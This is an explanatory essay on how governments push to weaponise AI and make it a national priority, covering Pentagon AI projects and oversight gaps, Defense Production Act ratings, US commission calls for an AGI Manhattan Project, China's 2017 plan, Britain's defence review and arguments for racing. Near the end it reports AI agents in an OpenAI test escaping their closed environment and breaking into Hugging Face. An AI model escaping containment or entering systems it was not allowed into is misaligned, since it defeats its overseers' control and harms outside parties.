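# Government pressure to weaponise AI and treat its development as a national priority

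## What counts as weaponising AI and as a national priority

Weaponising artificial intelligence (AI) means building or adapting it to cause harm in conflict, or to choose, plan or direct attacks. A government makes AI a national priority when it puts AI development ahead of other spending, rules or aims, arguing that the state depends on it. Leaders often argue for both at once because a rival is already doing the same, they say. But a government can do one without the other. An army can buy targeting software without the economy being reorganised around AI, and a finance ministry can subsidise AI research for use in factories and hospitals.

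Most of the documented cases are American and Chinese. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit the US Government Accountability Office published for Congress on 14 October 2026, covers part of the American history. The Department of Defense started Maven, its flagship project for finding objects in imagery and video, in 2017 and adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy that prioritised speed and called for an "AI first" fighting force.

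### The kinds of military AI

By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 AI "use cases", or specific situations in which part of the department uses AI. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO picked ten, one from each of ten parts of the department, and cautioned that the sample was too small to represent the whole department. A Russian press summary, AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, describes seven. The last column below sorts them by what the AI contributes.

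| Developer or user | What the AI does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Sensors on the planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle detect and track enemy drones in real time | Targeting |
| Navy and partners | Recognises targets automatically from uncrewed vessels | Targeting |
| Special Operations Command | CHAOS, a system that lets air and sea drones from different makers operate together | Autonomy |
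| Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University | AI agents bring data from several sources into one interface built on a large language model | Cyber operations |
| Marine Corps | A network of AI agents helps battalions and smaller units make decisions when they are short of supplies and out of contact with command | Decision support |
| Intelligence agencies | Searches satellite images and video for military objects | Intelligence |
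| Space Force | Watches objects in orbit and helps tell disguised weapons from debris | Intelligence |

(An AI agent is a program that carries out several steps of a task by itself, usually with a language model choosing the steps.)

This list leaves out logistics and office analysis, which are not weaponisation, though they account for much of the military's everyday use of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told an audience that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives several examples, including an Army chatbot that helps recruiters work out which waiver an applicant needs.

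Intelligence work is closer to weaponisation. Maven directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, and the response may be a strike, a diplomatic protest or nothing. The boundary with logistics is also unclear. At the event that MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave the hypothetical case of an AI system that uses maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment records to work out which units will be least ready to fight over the next 60 days. That assessment would be valuable to an enemy, even though no single document contained it.

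Decision-support and targeting tools bring AI into the choice of what to attack. Some only recognise targets. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes Army software trained on images from many environments so that it can pick out camouflaged targets from a drone. Other tools also recommend actions. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Weighs 8 AI Projects for Fight Tonight Funding* lists a proposed tool that would suggest which weapon to use against which target and generate courses of action. The attraction is speed, and *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) covers one example. A person still approves the strike, at least officially, but the software generates the options.

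Cyber operations need their own category because the weapon is itself software. An AI agent does much the same work to find a flaw in a network whether it is helping the network's owner repair the flaw or helping an attacker get in. Whether a cyber tool counts as weaponised AI therefore depends mostly on what its operators do with the flaws it finds.

Most people associate "military AI" with autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. By that definition, a drone that only flies itself does not qualify, and neither does a boat that only recognises a warship and reports it. The boat would qualify if it were armed and could fire on the warship without further action by an operator. The recognition software may be the same in both cases, so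 a list of projects like the one above is fairly weak evidence of how much a state has delegated to machines.

GAO examined oversight. Since 2021 the Pentagon has had six tenets for Responsible AI, an approach intended to keep AI lawful and trustworthy and thereby speed its adoption. Six of the ten offices told GAO they had identified operational risks in their projects. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Every office had taken at least one governance step, EconoTimes notes, and some projects were at an early stage. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts remained unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s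 ambitions* (2026). A working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before the January 2026 strategy. The answers describe the department as it was before that order, so Hegseth's push for speed can't simply be blamed for all this.

### How a state gives AI priority

Governments can prioritise a technology in mild or drastic ways. The steps below are roughly in order of severity, though states skip some and combine others.

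A strategy document costs almost nothing to produce and does not bind companies, but it influences officials, who learn from it what their superiors will reward. Hegseth's strategy set new timelines for AI development and required the department to measure what new AI contributes to missions.

A budget line is stronger evidence of intent, but it can be hard to interpret. The Washington Times (2026) reported that AI was one of four fields of Pentagon research that each received more than a billion dollars in 2025. The office that oversees this research estimated that it knew of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services were developing in those fields. If the Pentagon has trouble tracking its own programmes, outsiders should be cautious about inferring a rival's plans from its published budget.

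The next form of pressure is procurement preference, in which the state uses its buying power. GAO reports that the January 2026 strategy ties Responsible AI to models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, and makes model objectivity a primary procurement criterion. A company that keeps such constraints may still sell to everyone else, but it stands to lose a very large customer.

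American presidents use the Defense Production Act of 1950 when they want firmer measures. Parts of it work through incentives. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes how President Trump used it in 2026 to let munitions makers and the government draw up voluntary agreements about supply bottlenecks. Another part provides loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* explains how Trump opened these to five areas of the energy industry in April 2026. He found that the industry could not meet defence needs in time without federal help, and he waived the usual preconditions, including notice to Congress and findings on cost-effectiveness.

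The Act also lets the government compel suppliers through ratings on purchase orders. With some exceptions, a supplier must accept a rated order and schedule it ahead of orders with a lower rating or none. The two ratings are DO and the higher DX, and all DX orders rank equally. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority extends to the makers of small parts.

Suppose a factory can make 1,000 circuit boards a month. It has promised 700 to a cloud-computing company and 300 to the Army under a DO rating. A DX order then arrives for 500 boards, due the same month. The factory fills the DX order, then the Army's 300, and the cloud company gets 200 boards instead of 700. The government pays only for the boards it bought, so the cloud company bears the costs of the delay, which don't appear in any defence budget.

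The Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a short list of programmes that its most senior officials approve. In 2007 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, gave it to the mine-resistant trucks that troops needed in Iraq. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a much broader use of the rating, extending it to the whole AI "ecosystem".

In a crash programme, the state goes beyond giving certain orders priority and itself runs a large, urgent project with one technical goal. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. State ownership can follow, as it did when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put American nuclear materials and the plants that made them under government ownership. The state can also take partial ownership. In 2025, the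 US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel.

All of these steps depend on someone's judgment of what national defence requires, and that judgment can be stretched. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-wider idea of defence. Cato opposes industrial policy in general, so the criticism is unsurprising, but the Act's range of uses, from missiles to coal supply, is decent evidence for it.

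### Why AI is unlike a single weapon

The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across society, and compares it to the internet and the combustion engine. Most arms-race vocabulary therefore fits AI awkwardly.

Inspectors cannot count AI the way they count missiles, because the same language model may draft a report to Congress and summarise drone footage. A claim that a rival is "ahead in AI" may therefore mean that it has the best model, the most drones, or the army that has changed its habits fastest, and a state can lead on one of these while trailing on another.

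The effects of giving AI priority are also harder to contain. A DX rating for a missile programme reaches the finite set of suppliers that make the missile's parts, but the inputs to AI include advanced chips, data centres and electricity, which nearly every other industry also wants.

It is also hard to say when a national AI effort would be complete. The Manhattan Project had a test everyone could recognise, which was whether the bomb exploded. The nearest equivalent in AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but researchers do not agree on how they would know they had built it.

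Private companies build the leading American AI models, mainly for civilian customers. A government that wants those models for war has to persuade the companies, force them, or outbid their other customers.

### Pressure on governments and pressure by governments

"Pressure" here means both the pressure governments face and the pressure they apply. Governments come under pressure from reports about rivals, from commissions and legislators who take up those reports, and from what the rivals visibly do. They apply pressure to companies that limit military uses of their products and to their own armed services when these move slowly. The same minister can face pressure and pass it on. The Pentagon put pressure on a company in February 2026 with its ultimatum to the AI firm Anthropic, which prompted *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips,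 2026). Hegseth had put pressure on the services that January by complaining that the department ran on staffing and committee cycles of months and years.

The GAO audit shows how a report can change when it is covered abroad. Congress had asked for a review of whether the Pentagon was following its own rules on responsible AI. On 26 November, Vesti.ru's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны*, citing the state news agency RIA Novosti, presented the audit as news that the Pentagon intends to put AI into armoured vehicles and sea drones. The story omits the understaffed oversight office and the unfinished safeguards. There is no sign that anyone in the Russian government acted on it, but claims about a rival's progress draw on this sort of material.

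In what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950, steps that one state takes for its own defence make another feel threatened, and the other responds in kind. For example, the sensors on the Army's XM30 vehicle are meant to protect soldiers from drones. But a vehicle that survives drones can also advance where drones would have stopped it, so an opponent that relies on drones to hold its border may well build more of them, or smarter ones. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive equipment from offensive, which is especially hard with software because an update can change what a machine does without changing how it looks.

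*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) defines securitisation as presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The speech is only an attempt until the relevant audience accepts it. Hegseth made something close to such an attempt in a January speech quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He said military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", in which the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their makers intend. His speech fits this definition only loosely, because he did not claim that the country's survival was at stake. Nor has his audience entirely accepted his argument, since the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fill the staffing gap and give the council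 a charter, although it had carried out neither by 22 October.

Governments and their advisers have responded to this pressure in three main ways. Some want to race for a breakthrough because they believe the first state to reach AGI, or something beyond it, will gain an advantage large enough to justify the cost and risk of a crash programme. Others want their state to stay ahead through chips, skilled people and quick adoption, and think a single giant project is the wrong way to do it. A third group denies that AI development is a contest one state will win, and thinks that treating it as one makes everybody less safe. The three camps disagree about whether the rival is really racing, how long a lead would last, whether publicity and urgency provoke the other side, and whether making AI a national priority weakens safeguards.

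## How reports on military AI turn into government programmes

The people who write reports on a rival's military AI cannot spend public money or give orders, and most of these reports change nothing. Those that lead to a government programme tend to go through a similar series of stages, although some skip one.

The process begins with a gap claim, a public claim that a rival is ahead in a military technology or soon will be, such as the one American politicians made about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Analysts who study a rival's secret work are seldom certain, so they hedge, but the hedges tend to disappear as other people repeat the claim in shorter form, even when nobody lies. Suppose an analyst writes that by 2030 a rival could field drones that choose their own targets, if it keeps up its spending and can still import advanced chips. The report's summary leaves out the condition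 about chips, and a journalist with 300 words to fill leaves out the one about spending too. By the time a legislator reads the story aloud at a hearing, the claim is that the rival will have the drones by 2030.

Worried legislators need a specific proposal to vote on, but few members of Congress can design a technical programme. A commission that supplies finished legal text therefore has a large advantage over an expert who only warns of a problem. In the United States, the text usually goes into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members attach hundreds of provisions to it that would never get a separate vote. A president can act faster by executive order, but an order can't provide new money.

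The law or order then usually requires an official to write more reports. Legislators like this because it costs little and lets them check whether officials did as they were told. But it also gives some office the permanent job of describing the rival's progress, and that office's findings can become the next claim that the country is falling behind.

It is hard to tell what a report caused from what would have happened anyway. Commissions talk to officials who already have plans, so a recommendation may simply repeat an agency's earlier proposal. Shared wording, especially if it is unusual, is fairly good evidence that a report had an effect, but a bill or budget request that predates the report is good evidence that it did not.

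### A commission that drafted its own laws

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice-chair. The other commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They thought China could overtake America as the leading AI power within a decade if trends did not change.

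In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari describes the commission's mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. That mission already assumed part of what the commission would conclude. He recalls meetings with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government, and says nearly all the commission's partners agreed on "the urgency to invest more in AI innovation". They also agreed that democratic principles should guide the technology. This consensus is weaker evidence than it sounds, since many of the people who attend such meetings build or buy AI.

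The commissioners wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year, from 2 billion dollars in 2022 to 32 billion in 2026. For the Pentagon, they proposed at least 8 billion a year for AI research and development by 2025. Congress fell far short of the 32 billion. In May 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer recommended the same 32 billion a year in a "roadmap" for AI policy and credited the commission with the figure.

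The commissioners refused to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that states could not agree on a definition, that inspectors could not verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably break any promise. They also believed that a well-tested weapon could comply with the laws of war if a human commander had authorised its use. They did insist that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and they urged the US government to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in Lima in November 2024.

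The coverage of this position shows how a caveat can be lost. In January 2021, while the commissioners were discussing a draft, Work said that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". The Guardian's headline was that the US had a "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons. It left out that Work was describing a hypothesis, which research might refute.

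Individual provisions are more informative than a tally of how many recommendations became law, because in a tally moving an office would count for as much as a 32-billion-dollar budget. The commission's clearest successes came before its final report. During 2020 it sent Congress batches of recommendations with legislative text, and the NDAA that became law in January 2021 included several. One put the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the deputy defence secretary, and another let the defence secretary set up a steering committee on emerging technology. Few people outside the commission were demanding these administrative changes, and Congress probably would not have written them that year without it.

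The commissioners can claim much less credit for the largest sum of money. They called for about $35 billion to rebuild American chip manufacturing, and in 2022 Congress provided more than $50 billion through the CHIPS and Science Act. But legislators had introduced bills for chip subsidies in the summer of 2020, chipmakers were lobbying hard for them, and a chip shortage had stopped production lines at car factories. Congress would very likely have provided the money without the commission.

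NSCAI closed in October 2021, as Congress had intended. Schmidt then funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Bajraktari runs. It publishes reports on competition with China, though no law requires it to.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, by contrast, is permanent. Party leaders in Congress choose its twelve members, who publish a report every year. On 19 November 2024 they made 32 recommendations, and in the first they asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They also proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a DX rating to make the project a national priority.

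A DX rating gives a programme priority over a supplier's other customers, but no money. MeriTalk reported that the rating would give AI programmes "top funding and resources". A reader of that story could have supported the proposal without knowing that customers outside government would have to wait behind those programmes.

Two of the commissioners justified the programme in different ways. At a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024), Michael Kuiken argued that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage". Someone could accept that argument without believing that China was trying to reach AGI. Jacob Helberg, however, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

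The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of Helberg's claim and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommended racing to build it. Reuters had printed the claim without a challenge in a story of about 300 words, and far more people would read that story than the report. Lovely also listed mistakes that made him doubt the commissioners' grasp of the subject. They referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described the company OpenAI as a "closed model". They defined AGI sometimes as systems as good as people and sometimes as systems better than the sharpest human minds, so it was unclear what the project would have to achieve.

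One reader replied that Lovely's evidence was thin. Lovely had relied partly on a Chinese plan from 2017, which the reader said could not show what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024, because almost everyone who followed AI had changed their views since then. The reader also argued that the technical slips did not matter, since people can confuse product names and still be right that AGI would transform the balance of power. The reader doubted that China was racing, but thought American calls for a race might persuade it to start. Lovely answered that he had also cited newer material, and that a commission's failure to find evidence in such a long report was itself fairly convincing evidence.

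Lovely is right that people who propose a wartime mobilisation against a rival's project should show that the project exists, but his final inference goes too far. A public report cannot include secret intelligence, and the commissioners may not have looked very hard for evidence because Kuiken's argument did not depend on it. Their failure to cite evidence of a Chinese AGI project is a reason to distrust Helberg's sentence, but it is only weak evidence about whether the project exists.

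### What came of the recommendation

By November 2026 Congress had not created the project the commission asked for, but Congress and the White House had taken several smaller steps that resemble parts of it.

The order President Trump signed on 24 November 2025 to launch the Genesis Mission bears the closest resemblance, and he compared the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect its national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data. Researchers would use this platform to train scientific models, and AI agents would help them test hypotheses and run automated laboratories. The energy secretary had 60 days to name at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to demonstrate the platform on one of them, and must report progress every year.

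Apart from the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the order does not look much like the commission's proposal. It sets no goal of building AGI, it puts the Department of Energy in charge instead of the Pentagon, and it depends on money that Congress may not provide. The department had also proposed something similar in July 2024, four months before the commission reported, when it published plans for an initiative called FASST that would have used its data and supercomputers for AI research. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had opened a centre for AI security research the year before, according to The Washington Times. The department owns Oak Ridge, which grew out of the original Manhattan Project, so it hardly needed the commission to suggest the comparison.

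The 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and what it would mean for the armed forces. This is closer to the commission's concern, but the new body is an advisory committee, much like the one on emerging technology that NSCAI had secured five years earlier.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), from Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, would rewrite a section of the 2019 law that created NSCAI. It would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, with a dedicated group of analysts to follow the progress of China and other adversaries. At least once a year, the analysts would have to produce a classified assessment of rivals' military AI, including autonomous weapons and electronic warfare.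 They would also keep a secret database of Chinese programmes, covering the people who run them, the suppliers they depend on and estimates of when they will succeed. Congress would get a first report on the initiative within 180 days, then annual reports, each with a classified annex on China.

The 2024 proposal survives here as a required study. The chief AI officer would have to assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, including its size, location, staff and defences against spies. The study would not commit anyone to building the project, but it could produce the detailed plan that a later Congress would need. Harrigan also defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across "a wide variety of domains", which is easier to meet than the commission's "all cognitive domains". Officials using his definition could announce years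 sooner that a rival was close to AGI.

The amendment has some good points. It would require the analysts to look for ways to avoid the dangers of competition as well as ways to win it, and at least half of the technical staff would need graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. A team like that might have caught the mistakes Lovely found. I would worry more about the incentives of a team of lobbyists, but analysts whose job is to track a threat will find it awkward to report every year that the threat is small. Because the assessments would be secret, outsiders could not check them.

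The House spent very little time on Harrigan's proposal. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists it as number 153 in a block of 54 amendments, which the House adopted together by voice vote. Debate on the whole block was limited to 40 minutes, or about 44 seconds per amendment. Other amendments in the block dealt with LED lighting on ships and anaesthesia for children's dentistry, and one renewed the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating. Members who relied on the official summary, which the House Rules Committee drew from information that sponsors supplied, would have learned that the amendment was about tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter it. The summary doesn't mention AGI or the study of a Pentagon-led project.

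The amendment is not yet law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the whole bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, eight days after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a joint text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats were about to take control of both. The main disputes were over total defence spending and military action against Iran, so Harrigan's provision could be kept or dropped for reasons unrelated to AI.

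Meanwhile Trump had acted alone, announcing on 4 October 2026 a small task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America's lead in AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, and its members include Emil Michael from the Pentagon and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies among the groups it must consult. Its first product is a report, due within 120 days, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role.

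"Super intelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. But five days before the announcement, Trump had ordered agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. In the same order, he asked officials to propose a federal definition, according to Eastern Eye. The government has promised to stay ahead in super intelligence before defining it, and a reader abroad could easily mistake the change of vocabulary for the launch of an AGI project.

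The 2024 report probably had little to do with Clayton's appointment, although he sounded like Kuiken when he told The Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Trump linked the Force to an accord he had just reached with technology companies, and Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* adds that he had promised an AI task force a month earlier, when lawmakers were arguing over regulation. The Force will also examine how organisations report AI-related hacks and breaches, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which suggests that officials were thinking about recent incidents too.

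The commission may have had more influence through its people than through its text. Helberg joined the State Department in 2025 as under secretary for economic affairs, where he could work on policy directly instead of making recommendations to Congress.

### China's plan of 2017

In the Chinese case, American work supplied the alarm. China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage had targets for the size of the industry:

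| Year | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | more than 150 billion | more than 1 trillion |
| 2025 | more than 400 billion | more than 5 trillion |
| 2030 | more than 1 trillion | more than 10 trillion |

A trillion yuan was then worth about 150 billion dollars. Lovely pointed out that the 2030 figure was only modestly above what market forecasters later expected of China anyway. These are industrial policy targets. The military part of the plan called for civilian and military researchers to share their results, but the planners set no date for AGI and described no single project to build it.

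Two victories by AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, preceded the plan. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one, and in May 2017, in China, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Millions of Chinese viewers had watched an American company's program win, so no analyst had to claim that China was behind. In *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times that two professors who had advised the government said Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), described Chinese military strategists who saw AlphaGo's play as a sign that machines might one day help to command a battle.

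The second event came in October 2016, when the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a strategic plan for federal research. Chinese policymakers read American strategy closely, and their 2017 plan covers much of the same ground, including long-term research, training and safety. The documents may have mattered more in Beijing than in Washington, where they lost most of their influence when the administration changed three months later.

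Even without AlphaGo and the American documents, China would very likely have had an AI plan of some kind. In July 2015, eight months before Lee's defeat, the State Council had named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy for bringing digital technology into the rest of the economy. Chinese engineers and technology executives were also asking for a national AI programme by then. AlphaGo and the American documents probably explain the plan's timing and how high in the state it reached.

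In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues instead that China's central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public at home. Beijing depends on provinces and firms to carry out its plans, but they have their own priorities, and telling them that the nation's security is at stake is a way to get their attention. Zeng also traces the message to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the Communist Party's concern for its own survival. He thinks treating AI as a security matter could hurt China's aims for the technology.

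If Zeng is right, foreigners can easily misread these documents, because officials meant them for provincial governors. Americans who urged faster action often quoted the plan's goal for 2030. Congress created NSCAI in August 2018, thirteen months after the plan appeared, and its commissioners cited the plan as evidence of China's ambition.

### Britain's review of 2025

The British case is a useful comparison because it does not involve a race for AGI. The Labour government ordered a Strategic Defence Review within weeks of taking office in July 2024. Three outsiders led it: George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. They published 62 recommendations in June 2025, and the government immediately accepted all of them.

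AI appears throughout the review, and the most concrete project is a "digital targeting web". The government promised to deliver it by 2027 and backed it with a billion pounds. It would connect sensors, commands and weapons, so that a drone might find a target and software pass it to whichever aircraft or artillery battery could hit it soonest. The reviewers also wanted the Ministry of Defence to spend at least a tenth of its equipment budget on novel technologies.

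Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called Russia an immediate and pressing threat and China a sophisticated and persistent challenge, but it based its case for AI mainly on Ukraine, where the effects of cheap drones and quick targeting on armies were plain to see. Claims about a war in progress are easier to check than claims about a rival's laboratories, but they can still mislead, since the tactics that work on the Ukrainian front may not suit the North Atlantic.

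The government had settled most of the direction before the review. The ministry had published an AI strategy in 2022, the prime minister had announced higher defence spending in February 2025, and the Army tried out a prototype targeting network in Estonia that May. The review probably added the deadline and the ten per cent share. Ministers promised an investment plan for autumn 2025 that would show how they meant to pay for it all, but they missed the date.

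### Whether race messages move the public

Gap claims might also work by changing what voters will accept. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and comparing their answers.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, ran two survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Campaigners for a ban had cited a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, in which 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz suspected that the result depended on the question's lack of context. When he told some respondents that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, their support for American development rose significantly. Respondents were also much more willing to see the weapons used when told that this would protect American troops. The experiments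 are direct evidence that telling people others are developing a weapon can change their answers, at least in the minutes after they read the claim.

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested competing messages in a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. Each respondent read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, an appeal to common humanity, or, in the control group, no argument. All of them then considered two statements, one that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse, and the other that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantage.

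The wording limits what we can learn from the experiment. Everyone, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The researchers could therefore compare arguments about how to respond, but could not measure the effect of announcing a race. A respondent could also agree with both statements, as many politicians do. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who want to warn the public about an arms race have to explain the trade-offs between policies.

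Neither experiment followed respondents long enough to show whether the effect lasted, or exposed them to the competing messages of an ordinary election. Public opinion may not be the main channel anyway. The House passed Harrigan's amendment in a bundle, without a recorded vote, and few voters can have known about it.

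## The case for racing to a breakthrough

The fullest argument for racing is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, five months before the US-China Commission called for a Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people, thought AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030, and that whichever country got there first would dominate the rest. Lawfare, a national security publication, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. This gave him a financial reason to want people to believe him, but he also stood to lose money if he was wrong.

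### From growing capability to a government project

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he estimates that better algorithms contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same computing power goes roughly three times as far each year. Over four years that makes a hundredfold gain, in addition to the gains from the many extra chips companies were buying. He expects the models to become good enough to do AI research themselves. A hundred million copies working around the clock could then fit a decade of progress into a year, which he calls an intelligence explosion.

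The chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that Washington will react much as it did in early 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country and spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941.

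With AI, he expects the shocks to include enormous company valuations, software agents doing office work, and a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model hacking critical systems by itself. In his scenario, officials then ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading companies agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, Congress pays for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

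*Situational Awareness* presents a state takeover of AI development mainly as a prediction. It has persuaded some readers of its premises but not of this conclusion. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, for example, accepts that AI will grow quickly and become essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. The American armed forces, after all, have depended on microchips for half a century and still buy them from private companies.

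Some of the forecasts can now be compared with events:

| Forecast of June 2024 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models will improve by doing more computing while they answer | Held. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024 |
| Electricity will limit the largest data centres more than chips will | Largely held |
| Models will beat people with PhDs at solving problems by 2025 or 2026 | Held on some written tests. OpenAI reported that o1 outscored experts on GPQA, a set of hard science questions |
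| A frightening demonstration will alarm officials | The demonstration came, but the White House played down the danger |
| Key breakthroughs will leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless the labs tighten security | Unproven. Chinese companies have also advanced by other means |
| The leading labs will merge into a national project between late 2026 and 2028 | Not so far |
| AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030 | Not due yet |

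In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach also finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. He notes that the government loosened its controls on chip exports, although Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026). Aschenbrenner had expected such a demonstration to push the state towards taking control. Instead, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and the Pentagon wanted those companies to keep going. His technical forecasts deserve some credit, but they are little evidence of whether superintelligence would win wars.

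### A rival that will not stop

Aschenbrenner argues against slowing down on the grounds that China's leaders will eventually realise what AGI could do for their power and pursue it with everything they have, and that no treaty could reliably restrain them. If he is right about both, superintelligence would still be built if the United States slowed down, but China would build it first.

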